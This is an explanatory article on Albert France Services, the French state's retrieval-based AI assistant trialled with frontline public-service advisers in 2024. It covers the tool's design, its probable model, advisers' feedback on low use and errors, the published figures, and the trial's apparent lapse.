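# Albert France Services: the French state's AI assistant for frontline public-service advisers

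## What was Albert France Services, and where was it tried?

Albert France Services was a generative AI assistant for the staff of France Services, the French network of local counters where people get in-person help with administrative procedures. DINUM, the French state's interministerial digital directorate, built it and began testing it with volunteer advisers in January 2024. Advisers could enter a visitor's question and get a proposed answer with references to official documents. The trial involved about 60 advisers at 26 of the network's roughly 2,700 counters.

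### The France Services network

Most French administrative procedures now happen online. According to a Sénat summary report on access to public services, 73% of people in France completed a procedure online in 2024. People who cannot do so, or who get stuck halfway, can go to a France Services counter, where an adviser (*conseiller France Services*) helps them with the procedures of several public bodies. In his 2024 speech *Transformer l'Etat*, Gabriel Attal, then Prime Minister, described the idea as a single place in every canton (a subdivision of a French department) for everything essential to do with jobs, health, pensions and taxes. The speech is also the main public account of how Albert began.

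France services' *Dossier de presse* (2024) gives a wide range of example requests, including filing taxes, preparing for retirement, starting an application for an identity card, claiming housing benefit or the minimum income, getting medical costs reimbursed, looking for work, and dealing with a legal dispute or an unpaid energy bill. Separate institutions handle these requests, each with its own rules and website: the tax administration, the family-benefit, health-insurance and pension funds, the farmers' social security fund (MSA), the employment agency France Travail, the post office, and the interior and justice ministries.

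The list of partners was growing as the trial began. In its press kit for the April 2024 interministerial committee on public transformation, the French government reported that the counters had added two partners at the start of that year, for the energy voucher and for the state's home-renovation and home-adaptation grants. It planned to add Urssaf, which collects social contributions, for people who employ someone at home and for micro-entrepreneurs, first in about twenty departments and then everywhere in 2025. Attal added supplementary pensions to the list. Advisers are generalists, and each new partner brings another set of rules to navigate. The government argued that advisers sometimes face complex questions and that Albert France Services would help them find and organise the information.

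A local body runs each counter and employs its staff. This body may be a municipality, a group of municipalities, a department, an association, or one of the partner institutions, so most advisers do not work for the state. DINUM therefore offered its software largely to other employers' staff, and it worked with counters that volunteered.

France Services had 2,700 counters in April 2024, including 153 buses, according to the French government. They handled about 900,000 requests for help in January 2024, or roughly 330 per counter. The government reported 96% user satisfaction and said that 95% of the population lived within 20 minutes of a counter. The press kit gives no total for advisers, but it gives a figure of 7,700 France Services staff trained to help with home-renovation procedures, so there were at least that many. The government wanted up to 3,000 counters. The press kit gives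 2027 as the target date, while Attal, speaking on the same occasion, gave 2026.

### DINUM and the origin of Albert

DINUM gave the name "Albert" to all its generative AI work for public servants, and Albert France Services was one application of it. According to Attal, the project goes back to April 2023, when an engineer called Ulrich, who had spent nine years in the private sector, met DINUM's staff at a public-service careers forum. Ulrich wrote the first lines of code in June 2023 and worked on the project with eight colleagues. According to its 2023 annual report, DINUM launched ALLiaNCE on 5 July, an incubator for public-sector AI products that brings administrations together with companies and research institutes. The 2024 report lists the France Services application, as "Albert MFS", among eight AI products developed with the incubator.

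Attal called Albert a "100% sovereign" French AI. *Artificial intelligence and public services "sandbox"*, from the data-protection authority CNIL, describes it more soberly as a project built on an open language model to help civil servants search for information and word their replies to users. France Services is one of several uses in development. The CNIL chose Albert as one of eight projects that its staff would support for several months.

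The name Albert now also covers shared infrastructure. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) describes a service that gives ministries and public teams access to a selection of AI models through one secure interface, so that each does not have to build its own. This service is separate from the assistant that advisers tried in 2024, and figures for one do not apply to the other.

### The Services Publics+ trial, and a common confusion

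The French administration had begun testing generative AI before Albert France Services. On 5 October 2023 Stanislas Guerini, the minister for public transformation and the civil service, presented a state AI strategy and opened a trial on Services Publics+, a programme in which users post accounts of their dealings with public services and staff reply in writing. *Stanislas GUERINI expérimente l'intelligence artificielle générative dans les services publics* (Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques, 2023) describes a plan to equip 1,000 volunteer staff with a tool to help them write these replies. The tool would draft each reply from anonymised data, and a member of staff would check and edit it before sending.

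Two months later the government published results, in DINUM's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), a press release dated 12 December:

- AI had helped with one reply in two in the participating services.
- The average response time had fallen from 7 days to 3.
- 70% of staff felt positive about using the tool.
- 74% of users were satisfied with the reply they received.

All four figures are for Services Publics+. The same press release describes Albert separately, "en parallèle" ("in parallel"), as a tool that DINUM was still developing and that France Services advisers would receive later. No adviser used Albert in the trial that produced these figures, so they do not show how Albert performed at a counter.

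The fall from 7 days to 3 refers to the time taken to send Services Publics+ replies, which are written responses to comments left online. It has no equivalent at a France Services counter, where the person is sitting across the desk and what matters is whether the adviser finds the right rule during the conversation. The two projects are easily confused because they share a press release, and because in October the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques had described the work at France Services as an extension of the same experiment, under the joint direction of DINUM and its sister directorate for public transformation, the DITP.

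The response-time figure is also less reliable than it looks. By April 2024 the French government was reporting on 1,700 staff instead of 1,000, who found the drafts useful in 75% of cases, and it put the fall in response time at 19 days to 3. The end point is the same in both versions, but the starting point nearly tripled, so the reported cut rose from 57% to 84%. Neither government document explains the change. The services that joined after December may have been slower to begin with, but this is a guess. The government also reported no comparison with similar services that went without the tool, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the attention that a ministerial trial brings.

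Services Publics+ continued as a separate programme. DITP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025) dates the directorate's use of AI in the programme to 2023 and lists the gendarmerie, the tax administration and the pension and family-benefit funds among the services involved. In 2024, DITP added a function that analyses users' comments and suggests improvements.

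### From promise to first use

On 5 October 2023, the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques promised to extend the AI experiment to France Services staff by the end of the year, the first public date for AI at the counters. On 12 December, DINUM said instead that Albert would go to volunteer advisers "in the coming months". DINUM's annual report gives 12 December as Albert's launch date, although for France Services it was only the date of an announcement.

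The earliest documented start at a counter was on 22 January 2024 in Vienne, the department around Poitiers. Préfecture de la Vienne's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), a press release from the state's local representative, announced that advisers would try Albert in their daily work from that day. It also contains the earliest mention of the 26 counters selected across the country since October 2023, and it said the experiment was not meant to replace advisers.

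On 23 April 2024, after visiting a France Services counter, Attal announced at Sceaux, south of Paris, that a sovereign French AI was now at the service of the French people. His examples, all from outside France Services, were tax enquiries, environmental permits, university teaching and subtitles for lectures. In the accompanying press kit, the French government reported that a France Services trial had been under way since January with about 60 volunteer advisers at 26 pilot counters. Guerini spoke about Albert again in May, telling JDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024) in an interview that the OECD and the European Union were taking a strong interest in it.

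The confirmed deployment was much smaller than the language of the speech suggested. It covered 26 counters, just under 1% of the network, and 60 of the network's at least 7,700 advisers, also less than 1%. The press kit's entry on Albert France Services gives no date or target for expansion. By contrast, the government planned a similar chatbot for the 20,000 gendarmes who receive the public and wanted half of them to be using it by the end of 2025.

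Starting small fit the way DINUM worked. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said the team works in short cycles and adjusts each experiment quickly as feedback arrives from the field. But any findings from the trial rest on a few dozen volunteers.

It is also not certain when those 60 people began using Albert. The French government says advisers tested it after several weeks of training. If the trial included that training, some of the 60 may not have used the tool with visitors until well after January.

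### The pilot counters

No full list of the 26 counters appears to have been published. The only sites that an official source from the time names are the five in Vienne, which the Préfecture de la Vienne listed on 22 January 2024:

| Counter | Department | Number of advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Haut-Poitou (several sites, run by a grouping of municipalities) | Vienne | not given |
| Saint-Martin-la-Pallu | Vienne | not given |
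| Montmorillon | Vienne | not given |
| Chauvigny | Vienne | not given |
| Pleumartin | Vienne | not given |

Vienne supplied nearly a fifth of the pilot counters because five of its counters volunteered, and nothing suggests that DINUM was aiming for a representative sample of the network. The national totals average between two and three advisers per counter, but there is no published breakdown by site. Attal praised the counter visited on 23 April as exemplary but did not call it a pilot, so it does not belong on the list of pilots.

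A site could take months to join. Haute-Garonne, the department around Toulouse, first had contact with DINUM in November 2023, about a month after the government presented its AI strategy. Advisers there started using Albert about eight months later, around July 2024, in a *Maison départementale de proximité*, a neighbourhood office of the departmental council. By then Vienne's advisers had had access for about half a year.

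The late start also makes the national count unclear. The government reported 26 pilot counters in April, roughly three months before Haute-Garonne began. Either the 26 included counters that DINUM had selected but not yet equipped, in which case fewer than 26 were active that spring, or Haute-Garonne was added later and the trial grew beyond its published size. Without a list of sites, it is impossible to tell which. This matters because the fullest feedback on the tool comes from Haute-Garonne.

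## How did the tool turn an adviser's question into an answer?

An adviser typed a visitor's question into a web page. Software searched a collection of official texts for relevant passages, and a language model used them to write an answer. DINUM published much of the code through its data department, Etalab, so most of the components can be identified by name and version number. The public code does not show how DINUM set them up for the pilot counters.

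### Searching before writing

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in the text it was trained on. The *Guide de la génération augmentée par récupération (RAG)* (2024), from the French state's business directorate, the Direction générale des entreprises, notes that general-purpose models learn from general texts and lack the specific context of the organisation using them. A model that answers a question about a French benefit using only its training may give a rule that has expired or never existed. Specialists call such inventions hallucinations.

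In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first finds passages that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages. According to Hub France IA's *Comment fonctionne un RAG ?* (2025), the main aim is to reduce hallucinations by relying on up-to-date external data. When a rule changes, staff can replace the document without retraining the model.

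The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. Albert used both methods. Rambaud and Vermeillet (2024) compared them in *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude*, a Sénat report, when discussing tools at the tax administration. They considered fine-tuning slower to set up, more expensive and more prone to hallucination, although a fine-tuned model usually answers faster.

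### The documents and the search

Service-public.fr, the state's website on rights and procedures, is the only document source that official reports name. Dufour, Luccioni and Achille (2024), in *Analyse des impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur les grands métiers du ministère*, give it as an example of the databases Albert could search. All three are agriculture ministry inspectors, and they interviewed two of Etalab's managers. Etalab's *France services backend* (2024), the public page for the application's code, refers only to "official French data sources".

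Neither source gives a full list of the texts Albert searched, so it is unclear whether it also searched the websites of France Services partners, such as the pension and family-benefit funds. An adviser with an unusual case may need details that only the fund concerned publishes. It is also unclear how often DINUM updated the texts.

Dufour and colleagues describe preparing the texts for search by cutting them into small blocks, often single paragraphs, and adding enough context for each block to make sense alone. For example, a paragraph that begins "in this case, the limit is higher" needs the heading that explains which case. Another model then turns each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software can convert a question in the same way and look for the blocks with the closest numbers, so a question about "my late husband's pension" can match a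 page about survivor's pensions even if they share few words.

The component list in Etalab's *franceservices-backend* fits this description and also includes a conventional search engine:

| Task | Component | Version listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | Beautiful Soup | 4.12.3 |
| Cutting texts into blocks | LangChain text splitters | 0.0.1 |
| Searching by words | Elasticsearch | 8.9.0 and 8.14.0 |
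| Storing and comparing embeddings | Qdrant | 1.5.0 (database), 1.5.4 and 1.10.1 (client) |
| Passing requests between programs | FastAPI | 0.110.0 |

Word search works well for exact terms, such as a form number, while embeddings work better when a visitor describes a problem in everyday language. The list does not show whether Albert combined the two methods at the counters, or how it ranked the results.

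Etalab created the public code page on 7 February 2024, about two weeks after advisers in Vienne began using Albert, so the page may not contain the first version they used. Development continued through the year. piwheels' *pyalbert*, a release list for Albert's software toolkit, shows five versions between 8 and 10 August 2024. Etalab's *Albert* describes one of those versions as a general toolkit, with one service for running the models and another for querying them with a document base. A later version of the same package is titled *France services backend*. Advisers who started in January may well have used noticeably different software from those who started in July.

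### The language model

No public source names the model that answered advisers' questions at the counters. The best candidate for the early months is Guillaume Tell, which Etalab built on Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI.

Rambaud and Vermeillet reported in April 2024 that DINUM had started with Llama 2, from the American company Meta, and then switched to Mistral 7B. They also reported that it had used a third model, Anthropic's Claude 2, for the separate Services Publics+ trial. The models of late 2023 are therefore a poor guide to which model France Services advisers used. The report is better evidence of DINUM's plans than of the tool advisers had, because it still gave mid-2024 as Albert's expected arrival date at France Services, although the trial had begun in January.

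The timing and the files suggest that the tool used the Guillaume Tell model. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, gives the model's publication date as 17 January 2024 in its summary, *guillaumetell-7b* (2024), five days before the start in Vienne. The file history in AgentPublic's *guillaumetell-7b*, on the French administration's model-sharing page, mentions a file called "references_mfs_corpus.json". MFS is the usual abbreviation for *Maisons France Services*, and DINUM's annual report calls the counter application "Albert MFS".

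DINUM may have changed models later. AgentPublic also lists Albert Light, built on Llama 2, and variants built on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. In November 2024, Dufour and colleagues still named only Llama 2 and Mistral as the basis of Albert, and did not say which one France Services used.

Accounts of the training differ too. According to Rambaud and Vermeillet, DINUM fine-tuned Albert mainly on 43,000 question-and-answer sheets from the Services Publics+ website, plus 40,000 questions generated from Service-public.fr information sheets. The summary of *guillaumetell-7b* gives a total of 8,880 training examples, all designed to teach the model to answer from passages it is given. The two accounts may describe different models or different stages of the work.

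Etalab tested the Guillaume Tell model with five passages per question. Featherless lists the model's limit as about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and the question, passages and answer have to fit within it. Long official pages would not fit whole, so the answer depended heavily on which passages the search selected.

The two senators, Rambaud and Vermeillet, doubted that a model as small as Mistral 7B was a good choice. It has 7.3 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. They argued that GPT-4 or Mistral Large would perform far better without any fine-tuning, and that insisting on a "sovereign" model made little sense for simple questions about public information. They cited no test on questions from the counters. Retrieval makes up for part of a small model's weakness, because the model does not have to remember the rules. But their objection stands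 on whether the model can read those rules correctly, because administrative texts contain many conditions and exceptions.

### What appeared on the screen

DINUM later said in a press release that it had developed the application with the Agence nationale de la cohésion des territoires, the state agency responsible for the France Services network. The counters had their own web interface, separate from the software that searched the documents and ran the model.

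Advisers received information, related sources, frequently asked questions and practical links, according to an OECD description quoted in the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). The sources let an adviser compare the answer with the official text. The frequently asked questions could bring up something the visitor had not thought to ask, and the links could lead to the next step in the procedure.

The component list in Etalab's *franceservices-frontend* code includes the French state's standard design elements, a tool for printing part of a page, and another for displaying text while the server is still sending it. An adviser may have been able to watch the answer appear and print it for the visitor, but the list alone does not prove that these features were available during the trial.

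### How a sourced answer can still be wrong

Retrieval reduces invented answers, but errors can still occur. The document base may lack the right page or hold an old version. If the page is old, the model may give last year's rule and cite a genuine official source for it. The search may return a passage about a similar benefit, or about the right benefit for a different group of people. Even with the right passage, the model may overlook an exception, combine two conditions or add something from its training that the passage does not contain.

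These errors need different remedies. DINUM could fix an outdated page by updating the documents, and a poor match by improving the search or the way it split the texts. If the model misread the text, DINUM would need a better model or clearer instructions. A wrong answer looks much the same to the adviser in every case, so advisers' feedback would have to include the question and the sources as well as the answer to be useful.

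### An illustration: a survivor's pension

In this invented example, a woman comes to a France Services counter after her husband's death. A neighbour has told her that she may be able to receive part of his pension, and she asks how to apply. The adviser types: "What are the conditions for a survivor's pension?"

The software looks for passages about the *pension de réversion*, the French term for this pension. There are several pension schemes, including separate ones for private-sector employees and civil servants, and each has its own rules. Nothing in the question indicates which scheme applies. Suppose the five passages the software selects all concern private-sector employees. The model writes a clear answer from them, and the screen shows a link to a real official page. Every sentence in the answer may agree with that page.

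However, the husband was a civil servant who taught in a state school, so the answer describes the wrong scheme. The woman could leave believing she has no claim, or prepare an application on the wrong basis.

The adviser can catch the mistake by opening the source and noticing that it covers private-sector employees. They can then ask where the husband worked and type a more specific question: "What are the conditions for a survivor's pension if the husband was a civil servant?" This makes the search more likely to find the right page. If he had also worked in the private sector, his widow might have rights under both schemes, and the adviser would need to check both sets of rules.

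Before helping her apply, the adviser checks the current official page for any conditions on age, income or marriage, and contacts the pension fund if the case is still unclear. The tool could find rules, but it relied on the adviser to find out which facts mattered. An experienced adviser would probably have asked about the husband's career before typing anything.

### What advisers used it for

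From the available descriptions, advisers seem to have used the tool to look up information while a visitor was at the counter. Dufour and colleagues describe the France Services trial as a test of an information-search tool that helped staff answer users' questions. Rambaud and Vermeillet likewise wrote about helping advisers give reliable answers in real time, and considered the network an excellent place for such a tool.

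No source shows that advisers used Albert to draft letters, emails or other written replies for visitors. Dufour and colleagues list email drafting, such as a message about a change of address, among the uses of Albert in general, but for France Services they mention searching for documents, producing summaries and giving personalised answers. The backend contains a component for sending email, but applications often need one to manage user accounts, so its presence is weak evidence of how advisers used the tool.

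Albert's answers were "personalised" only to the circumstances that an adviser typed in. Rambaud and Vermeillet noted that it had no access to visitors' individual files. It could explain the general rules for a housing benefit, for example, but not why a particular visitor's payment had stopped. For that, the adviser still had to use the institution's own service or contact its staff.

### The safeguards

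DINUM offered Albert only to volunteer advisers, and visitors did not use it directly. Rambaud and Vermeillet supported keeping an adviser between the tool and the public because it might hallucinate and because they thought DINUM did not yet have enough command of the technology. They wanted the project to go further in the long run, and regretted that people could not consult Albert from home.

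Human checking is also vulnerable to automation bias, which Dufour and colleagues define as people's tendency to favour an AI system's recommendations over their own analysis. The risk is greatest when an adviser knows least about the subject, which is also when the tool should be most useful. A visible source helps only if the adviser opens it, which takes time while a visitor waits. No published figure shows how often advisers opened the sources.

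According to Rambaud and Vermeillet, the state ran Albert on its own servers rather than a private cloud service. This gave DINUM more control over the questions advisers entered. Advisers still had to be careful with personal data, since people come to the counters with problems involving health, debt or family breakdown. In the survivor's pension example, the adviser needs to enter the husband's type of employment but not his name or social security number.

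Dufour and colleagues report that DINUM worked with the CNIL and with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and that Albert included measures to limit the personal data it handled. They do not describe these measures in detail. They recommended that local authorities run Albert on their own infrastructure for uses that required strict confidentiality. DINUM does not appear to have published specific rules on what France Services advisers could type or how long it kept their questions. The backend includes a PostgreSQL database, but the component list does not show whether it stored advisers' conversations with Albert.

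## What did advisers and DINUM report?

In February 2025, advisers in Haute-Garonne reported that they used Albert little and that some of its answers were wrong or beside the point. They also saw uses for it, especially for new colleagues. This is the only known detailed account from advisers. DINUM published the combined cost of eight AI products, including this one, but there are no known figures for the tool's own users, queries, satisfaction or accuracy.

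### The Haute-Garonne focus group

The feedback comes from a focus group of advisers, summarised in slides from February 2025. The advisers had started using the assistant around July 2024, so they had several months' experience, up to about seven, enough for the novelty to wear off.

The slides do not give the number of participants, so a criticism in the summary may come from one adviser or from everyone in the room. Pilot counters had two or three advisers each on average, so the group may have been very small. Focus groups are good for learning why people use or avoid a tool, but poor for measuring how common a view is, partly because colleagues influence each other as they talk. When DITP (2026) evaluated the Assistant, a later and more general AI tool for state employees, it reported 33 focus-group participants and added questionnaires, including one for staff who had not tried the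 tool.

### How much advisers used it

Use in Haute-Garonne was low, often limited to tests or a few queries a week. For most questions, advisers still relied on Google, Service-public.fr and their colleagues.

Nationally, 900,000 requests a month across at least 7,700 advisers comes to no more than about 26 requests per adviser per week. An adviser who asked Albert three questions a week would have used it for roughly one request in nine. Haute-Garonne may have been busier or quieter than average, and many visitors need help logging in or scanning a document, which requires no research. A few queries a week is still modest for a tool meant to help with daily work, but it is a larger share of the questions that need looking up than it first appears.

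These advisers had also volunteered for DINUM's trial. Volunteers tend to be more curious about a new tool than their colleagues, so use across the whole network might well have been even lower.

### What advisers found useful

Advisers mentioned speed and direct access to information. Albert gave an answer straight away, whereas a conventional search returns a list of pages, and the adviser has to choose one, open it and find the right paragraph. The state had hoped for something similar. When the trial began in Vienne, the Préfecture de la Vienne said the tool would let advisers find the right information more quickly.

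The speed is an impression, however, as nobody appears to have timed advisers with and without Albert on similar questions. A fair comparison would also have to include the time spent typing the question, reading the answer and checking the source, since confirming a fast answer on Service-public.fr could cancel out the time saved.

Albert could also help new advisers, who have to deal with pensions, taxes, housing benefit and identity documents in the same morning, often without knowing which institution is responsible or what the procedure is called. They can start by asking Albert a question in plain language. At a small counter, there may be no experienced colleague to ask.

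The last benefit was confirming specific points, such as a document the visitor must provide, when the adviser already has a good idea of the answer. This is probably the safest way to use such a tool, because the adviser knows enough to notice an odd reply. It also saves the least time, since the adviser could often have managed without it.

### What advisers criticised

Some of Albert's answers were wrong or irrelevant. Advisers gave their impressions, and there is no sign that specialists graded a set of answers, so their feedback can't be used to estimate an error rate.

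Low use makes those impressions less reliable. At three questions a week, an adviser would have seen about 84 answers in seven months. About four of those would have been wrong if the error rate was one in twenty, and about eight if it was one in ten. Few people could tell those rates apart from memory. Advisers may also miss mistakes on subjects they do not know well, so there could be more errors than they realised. There could also be fewer than their comments suggest, because people remember a bad answer longer than a routine good one.

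Phrasing a query for Albert was extra work. An adviser can type two or three words into Google and adjust them after seeing the results. Albert needed a fuller question with the facts that decided the case, and the adviser had to identify those facts while talking to the visitor.

Advisers also doubted that Albert could handle complex cases, which considerably limits its value because experienced advisers need the least help with simple ones. The government had presented the tool as support for complex questions, but advisers in Haute-Garonne trusted it least on those.

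Finally, advisers in the focus group feared losing their research skills. An adviser who looks up a rule on an official site also learns how the site is organised, which exceptions exist and what related benefits are available. Someone who receives a finished answer may learn less. New advisers have the most to gain from quick answers, but they have not yet built up the skills their colleagues were afraid of losing. A few months of light use were unlikely to show whether the fear was justified.

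### The subjects that needed work

The feedback also listed subjects on which Albert needed to improve. They included foreigners' rights, survivor's pensions and housing for apprentices.

All three depend heavily on personal circumstances. A foreign resident's rights can vary with nationality, type of residence permit and length of stay, and a survivor's pension varies with the scheme. Help with an apprentice's housing may depend on age, income and employer, and may come from more than one body. A short question such as "Can an apprentice get help with rent?" leaves out most of what the software needs to find the right passage.

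The list does not show whether the documents, the search or the model was at fault. It is still more useful to developers than a general complaint about quality, because they can write test questions on each weak subject and see whether a new version does better.

### Why use stayed low

The simplest explanation is that the tool was not good enough. An adviser who gets a wrong answer early on has good reason to go back to sources that have worked for years. A mistake may lead a visitor to miss a payment or prepare the wrong application, and the adviser may have to face that person again.

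Training may also have been a factor. Advisers had to learn how to ask Albert good questions, and those who used it only a few times a week had little chance to practise. Vague questions would have produced poor answers, which would have discouraged further use. It is unclear whether advisers in Haute-Garonne, who started later, had the several weeks of training that the government described for the national trial.

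A third possibility is that many advisers did not need Albert. They knew the common procedures by heart, and for the rest they had Service-public.fr, which was also one of Albert's sources. They could also turn to a colleague, who could ask what the visitor's husband did for a living, remember a similar case from last month, and admit to not knowing. If this is right, even an accurate assistant would see little use among experienced staff. The comment that Albert could help newcomers fits this explanation well.

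Usage records would show a different pattern for each of the three causes. If errors were to blame, advisers would have been fairly keen at first and used Albert less after bad answers. If training was the problem, use should have risen after a workshop on phrasing questions. If advisers' existing knowledge explains it, new advisers should have used Albert much more than experienced ones, and mostly on unfamiliar subjects. No such records are public. Advisers had alternatives, but they also reportedly complained about Albert's answers, which suggests that the tool itself was at least part of the problem.

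### Feedback from the other counters

No comparable feedback has emerged from the rest of the pilot. The lack of feedback from Vienne is a serious gap because its advisers started about six months earlier and had more time to form habits. Without their views, it is impossible to tell whether low use was typical of the trial or specific to one department.

DINUM presented feedback on two AI assistants at an ALLiaNCE forum on 9 April 2025, according to *Ressources*, the index of its online guide to AI (guides.ia.numerique.gouv.fr). One assistant was for France Services staff and the other for staff who give the public information on labour law. The index entry does not name Albert, though the description fits, and it contains no results. The presentation came about two months after the Haute-Garonne slides, so it may have drawn on the same discussion, on other counters or on both.

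### The figures DINUM published

DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) puts the 2024 investment in its eight AI products, including Albert France Services, at 1.2 million euros. That averages 150,000 euros per product, but nothing indicates that DINUM divided the money equally. The figure also excludes spending in 2023, when work on Albert began. According to the report, all the products relied on shared state infrastructure, and it is unclear whether the 1.2 million euros includes any of that cost. The total cost of Albert France Services is therefore unknown, as is its cost per adviser or per answer.

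The report's page on AI gives results for three of the eight products, which it describes as among the most notable. Albert France Services is not one of them. Other published figures also concern AI in the French administration, and a reader could easily take them for results from the counters:

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million euros | Investment in eight AI products in 2024, including Albert France Services |
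| 5,500 hours | Teaching videos transcribed by Transcr'IA |
| Up to 1,000 requests a day | Use of Compar:IA, a platform for evaluating language models in French |
| 68 million photos | Images collected by Panoramax, a project to map the country in photographs |
| More than 70 projects and 100,000 requests a week | Use of Albert API, the shared service for public bodies |
| 70% of staff positive, 74% of users satisfied | The separate Services Publics+ trial of 2023 |

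The Albert API figures are the easiest to misread because the API and the advisers' assistant share the name Albert. The figures come from DINUM's page on Albert API, which also mentions very positive feedback on the shared service's ease of use, reliability and performance. That feedback is not about the assistant. Even if all 60 advisers in the France Services pilot had each asked five questions a week, they would have made 300 requests, or 0.3% of Albert API's weekly total.

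The missing result for Albert France Services is weak evidence of failure. Four other products on the list have no results on that page either, and a trial with about 60 advisers could not have produced numbers as large as 68 million photos. But DINUM did measure quality elsewhere. In a Gironde test described in the same annual report, an online form for filing police complaints took half as long to complete as before and led to half as many inadmissible complaints. The public would have learned far more from similar figures for Albert, such as the time taken to find a rule and the share of correct answers, than from a count of queries.

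The government described measurement as one of the purposes of these trials. In a June 2025 written reply to the deputy Karl Olive, Assemblée nationale's *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*, it said that DINUM's small experiments with volunteers made it possible to measure shorter processing times, greater accuracy and better replies to users. It also mentioned "promising results", but for tools developed with money from a public transformation fund, and it did not name France Services or give any numbers. Assemblée nationale's *Risques de l'utilisation de l'IA dans les décisions administratives*, a July 2025 written reply to the deputy Emmanuel Maurel, lists human control, traceability and checks for bias among DINUM's principles. It also gives no results from the counters, but Maurel had asked about security and data protection, so the government had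 less reason to include them.

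## What happened to the tool after the 2024 trial?

DINUM extended the trial slightly, to 35 counters by January 2025, and then seems to have let it lapse. No decision to expand, replace or close Albert France Services has come to light. As of September 2026, DINUM's website did not list it among the AI tools for public servants. DINUM had meanwhile put its effort into Albert API, its shared service for other public bodies, and the Assistant, a general-purpose chat tool for state employees.

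### The last traces of the tool

The latest known official evidence that the tool was in use is a 23 January 2025 press release inviting developers to a hackathon before the Paris AI summit. In it, DINUM listed Albert France Services among the projects the state had already invested in and described it as a chatbot deployed at 35 counters to help staff answer users.

The 35 counters were up from 26 in April 2024 but still made up only 1.3% of the network. The increase suggests that DINUM added counters during 2024, which may have included some in Haute-Garonne, where advisers started around July. DINUM did not say how many advisers had access or how often they used the tool. Within weeks, the advisers in Haute-Garonne reported that they used it little.

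The application was still in use at France Services counters three months after the last recorded change to its public code. Ecosyste.ms' *etalab-ia/franceservices-backend*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates that change to 17 October 2024. The index last updated its copy of the code on 18 October, so it would not show any changes DINUM made after that. An application can also run for months without new code.

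DINUM's annual report, published in September 2025, includes the tool but covers 2024, so it does not show that advisers still had access at the time of publication. A year later, the menu of DINUM's AI website listed three tools for staff: the Assistant, the AI functions in the state's office software, and a transcription service. The site had a separate page for products that the ALLiaNCE incubator supported in 2024, where one would expect to find Albert France Services. A few counters could still have been using the tool, but DINUM was not promoting it to new ones.

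The trial most likely lapsed without a formal decision. In its June 2025 reply to the deputy Karl Olive, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it wanted to scale up the products that had shown their impact, with a particular effort in education, health, justice and the ecological transition. Albert France Services had no published results to justify expansion, and public-service counters were not among the listed priorities. The cause may have been poor feedback, or DINUM may simply have moved its staff and money elsewhere. No official is known to have given either reason.

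### From an application to a shared service

The shared service, Albert API, had become the main project. In the foreword to the annual report, Stéphanie Schaer, then head of DINUM, wrote that the state had begun using generative AI in 2024, with administrations' access to Albert API. She did not mention the France Services counters.

Albert API connects other programs to models on DINUM's side and has no screen for an adviser to type into. For example, a ministry's developers can set up its case-management software to send each letter to the API with an instruction to summarise it. A model then writes the summary, and the ministry's software displays it.

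Public bodies can use several models through the API, both open and proprietary. DINUM also offers functions for reading scanned documents, sorting texts and turning them into embeddings, and for retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind the counter tool. The API follows the format that OpenAI uses for its own models, so developers can keep many of their existing tools. Outscale, a French cloud company, hosts the service. DINUM was still finalising a security-approved version for the state's internal data.

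The main reason for sharing one AI service is cost. The OECD explains that administrations had been developing AI projects in parallel, paying twice for the same things and making incompatible technical choices, while computing power remained expensive. A single service also lets DINUM track use and control spending. The state's own videoconferencing, document-editing and spreadsheet applications now use the shared service for their AI functions.

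The counter tool was built on Albert API. According to the annual report, all eight of the incubator's 2024 products ran on this API and on cloud hosting that met the state's security standard. Even if Albert France Services has ended, the API still exists, and another body could use it to build a new assistant for advisers.

That body would still have to choose the official texts, keep them up to date, design the screen and train the advisers. These tasks are a large part of the work, and they cover much of what advisers in Haute-Garonne complained about.

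In April 2025, DINUM and the state's business directorate also invited companies with generative AI products to come forward by 15 May, partly to help decide what to add to Albert's shared base (DINUM, 2025). Schaer told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that, under a government circular of 5 February, administrations should first use existing products, whether shared open-source software or commercial services, and develop their own only as a last resort (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026).

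The circular came a year after the last evidence that the tool was in use, so it cannot explain a halt in 2025. But it makes a second Albert built specifically for the counters harder to justify. DINUM is also small for its range of duties. Schaer puts its staff at 250 and its budget at about 55 million euros.

### A wider pattern of scattered projects

Many other AI projects in the French administration were small and separate too. Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026), from three government inspectorates, met more than 300 people and examined the problem for the Prime Minister's office in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*. DINUM had counted over 140 AI products across the state, ranging from none to 74 per ministry. Several ministries had built their own general-purpose tools for the same jobs, such as summarising and translating.

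The inspectors found no coordination or real pooling between administrations. Spending was also scattered. Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM, the directorate responsible for the state's digital strategy, committed 8.7 million euros to AI. Ministries committed 26.2 million, and the employment agency France Travail committed 18.7 million, more than twice as much as DINUM.

Cunéo and colleagues warned of a "graveyard of proof-of-concepts", meaning trials that show a tool can work but never become a lasting service. Albert France Services may be one of them. The inspectors still considered tools made for a particular job the most promising kind, provided that staff help to develop them, and wanted the bodies that do the job to take the lead. For France Services, those bodies would probably include the Agence nationale de la cohésion des territoires (ANCT), which runs the network, and partners such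 as the pension and family-benefit funds.

They also recommended giving all public officials a secure general-purpose tool, partly because many were already using commercial ones without permission. The Assistant was the obvious candidate, but only 10,000 testers had it at the time.

### The Assistant

The Assistant is a chat tool for office work. Staff can ask it to draft or correct a text, summarise a document, translate, write code or explain something. DINUM tested it from December 2025 to June 2026. A month before the test began, the finance ministry and DINUM signed an agreement for an interministerial AI trial with Mistral AI's Mistral Medium model (Ministère de l'économie, *Convention de délégation de gestion*, 2025). The dates suggest that this was the same trial.

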